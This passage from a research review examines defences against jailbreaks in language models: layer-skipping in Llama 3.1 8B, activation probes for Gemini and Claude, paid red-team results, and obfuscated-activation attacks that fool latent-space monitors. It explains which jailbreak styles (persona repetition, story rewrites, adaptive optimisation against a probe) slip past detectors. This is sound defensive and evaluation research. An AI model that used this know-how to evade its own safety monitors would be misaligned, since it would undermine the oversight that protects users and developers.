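where s is a weighted sum of the 20 numbers plus a constant. It treats a layer as susceptible if p is above 0.7. A layer with s = 1.5 has a p of 0.82, so the method skips it, while a layer with s = 0.5 has a p of 0.62 and stays.

The researchers tested this with 100 jailbreaks and 100 benign prompts on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already been edited to remove its refusals.

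| Intervention | Jailbreaks stopped | Jailbreaks still harmful | Benign prompts unaffected | Benign prompts disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping layers | 78 | 22 | 94 | 6 |
| Skipping attention only | 61 | 39 | 92 | 8 |

Most of the 22 remaining jailbreaks assigned the model a persona and repeated instructions about its identity, tone and format. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that this repetition kept some of the instructions effective despite the skipped layers. Other attacks may have spread their influence across so many layers that none crossed the threshold. A few were milder prompts that kept the jailbreak's framing but produced no explicitly harmful text. The researchers still counted these as failures.

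With only 100 prompts of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the share of jailbreaks stopped runs from about 69% to 85%. The definition of success is a bigger problem, because the researchers counted truncated, repetitive or incoherent text as stopping a jailbreak and don't report how many of the 78 replies were like this. They also don't give a success rate for the same prompts with every layer in place, so some of those prompts might have produced harmless replies anyway.

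The model had already lost its refusals, so the experiment can't show that skipping layers restores them. The method may just detect a jailbreak and then damage the model's computation. If so, responses to benign prompts would stay intact because the classifier rarely flags layers on those prompts, not because the skipped layers matter only to jailbreaks. Skipping the same number of random layers on the same prompts would test this, but the researchers report no such control. They decline to claim that the layers with the clearest separation cause jailbreaks.

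The test also covered a narrow range of attacks. It left out GCG and PAIR, and the training and test jailbreaks came from the same larger collection.

### Probes in Gemini and Claude

Developers of closed models have started to use activation probes in their products. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes designed to detect requests to carry out cyberattacks. They tested the probes on a set of harmful requests with known jailbreaks applied, and on requests from the same set that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Neither kind of prompt was used to train the probes or set their thresholds.

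| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Story rewrites missed | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 70.5% | 47.6% | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 3.0% | 14.2% | 1.0% | 75.4% |
| Selected probe | 2.4% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 19.7% |

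The two linear probes are trained on the activations in the same way but combine scores across a prompt differently. Suppose 10 harmful tokens score 5 and 990 other tokens score −1. The average over the whole prompt is −0.94, which looks harmless, but a moving average reaches nearly 5 at the harmful passage. A probe that averages over the whole prompt can therefore miss a jailbreak even when the activations contain a clear sign of harm. However, the moving-average probe flagged three-quarters of harmless conversations about security.

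The selected probe uses attention to weight tokens within short windows, then takes the highest window score. It missed few ordinary jailbreaks but over 40% of the story rewrites. An automated judge checked that the rewrites produced harmful replies, but the test didn't compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones, so it doesn't measure how well a probe predicts whether a jailbreak will work.

Anthropic has tested a similar approach on Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads activations from every layer as Claude processes the prompt and writes its reply. The researchers trained the probe to require consistent evidence over 16 tokens, so a single odd token is less likely to trigger it. If the probe's score is high, the system sends the conversation to a separate classifier and combines the two scores.

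In December 2025, the researchers ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, meaning its decisions didn't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the conversations the probe flagged. The probe works here as a first filter that takes little compute, and it would refuse far too much at that threshold if it acted alone.

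People paid to find jailbreaks also attacked this system and three others. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
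| Single classifier that reads prompt and reply | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well supported. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation for Claude Opus 4. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from the 0.38% published for the original system to 0.05%. However, the drop is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% in the table, and the single classifier and the two classifiers in sequence both refused less without using a probe.

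The gain in security is less certain. If the system with the probe had been as vulnerable as the two classifiers in sequence, testers would have found an average of 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about half the time. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between tests.

There is better evidence that activations add useful information. On a fixed set of about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and combining them worked better than either alone. The probe's scores also agreed less with the fine-tuned classifier's scores than the scores of two external classifiers agreed with each other. These results suggest that harmful exchanges remain recognisable in Claude's activations during many jailbreaks. But the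 probe uses activations from the reply as well as the prompt, so it may detect what Claude is writing rather than anything that explains why Claude didn't refuse.

### Attackers who target the monitor

Bailey and colleagues showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that attackers can defeat an activation monitor by optimising against it. This limits what the tests on fixed sets of prompts can show, because nobody designed those prompts to fool the monitor. Zou and colleagues make the same point about their own probes.

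Anthropic replies that fooling a model's internal representations is much harder than manipulating its output. The paid testers' results offer some support, since they found only one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours. But they attacked a closed model, so they lacked the access to activations that makes it practical to optimise an attack directly against a monitor. What testers find also depends on their incentives and time. With substantial effort and automated tools, experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks, which work on most dangerous questions in a field, against the earlier pair of classifiers.

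Another option is to combine monitors that make different mistakes. Suppose a probe and a classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% do. The lower agreement that Cunningham and colleagues measured is encouraging, though an attacker who targets both monitors may still find prompts that evade both.

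Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues arguing that doing so may be impossible.

### What success and failure say about the explanation

A detector's performance can be a poor guide to the cause of a jailbreak. Suppose, for example, that a model refuses when its refusal signal is above 2, and a detector flags prompts whose persona signal is above 3.

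| Prompt | Refusal signal | Persona signal | Model | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 4 | 0 | Refuses | No flag |
| Persona jailbreak | 1 | 5 | Answers | Flags |
| Persona jailbreak altered to evade the detector | 1 | 2 | Answers | No flag |
| Harmless story told in character | 0 | 5 | Answers | Flags |

The detector catches ordinary persona jailbreaks because the persona signal it measures usually changes along with the refusal signal, even though the persona signal plays no part in the decision to refuse. When an attacker hides the persona signal, the detector fails, but the jailbreak still works by lowering the refusal signal. An explanation based on the refusal signal would be correct in both cases.

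*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes could detect factual errors in language models, but steering failed to correct them in any of the seven models tested.

A successful defence can be similarly misleading. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model whose MLPs are called experts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmless replies to at least 99% under three attacks. But when the researchers forced the fine-tuned model to use its original routes while reading the prompt, the share fell to 54–61%. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to avoid the vulnerable experts without repairing them. A version trained to repair those experts stayed at 94% or above. Forcing a model onto routes it no longer uses might cause some of the drop, but the defence clearly depended on the new routes.

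An intervention can also make a model safer through components that the model hardly uses for safety. *TraceRouter++* (2026) identified pathways that seemed relevant to safety, then amplified or suppressed them. In Llama 3 8B, amplifying them raised the share of attacks blocked from 63.2% to 75.8%, but suppressing them lowered it only to 61.4%. In LLaVA 1.5 7B, which takes images as well as text, suppressing them lowered the share from 49.0% to 18.2%. The pathways can improve safety in both models, but only LLaVA seems to depend on them much.

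Even if a detector uses a signal that correctly explains known jailbreaks, it may fail against an adaptive attack, because the attacker may find a way to prevent refusal that leaves the signal unchanged. Such a failure would show that the explanation doesn't cover every jailbreak, but the explanation could still be right about the ones researchers studied.

Measuring a model's internal signals can help explain why a defence failed, which an attack's success rate alone does not show. Circuit breakers rest on the assumption that a harmful answer involves the same internal states whichever attack produced it. Bullwinkel and colleagues' probes scored the same harmful reply as less harmful when more of the Crescendo conversation came before it. This is evidence against the assumption for multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo, though Zou and colleagues had not claimed that circuit breakers cover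 such attacks.
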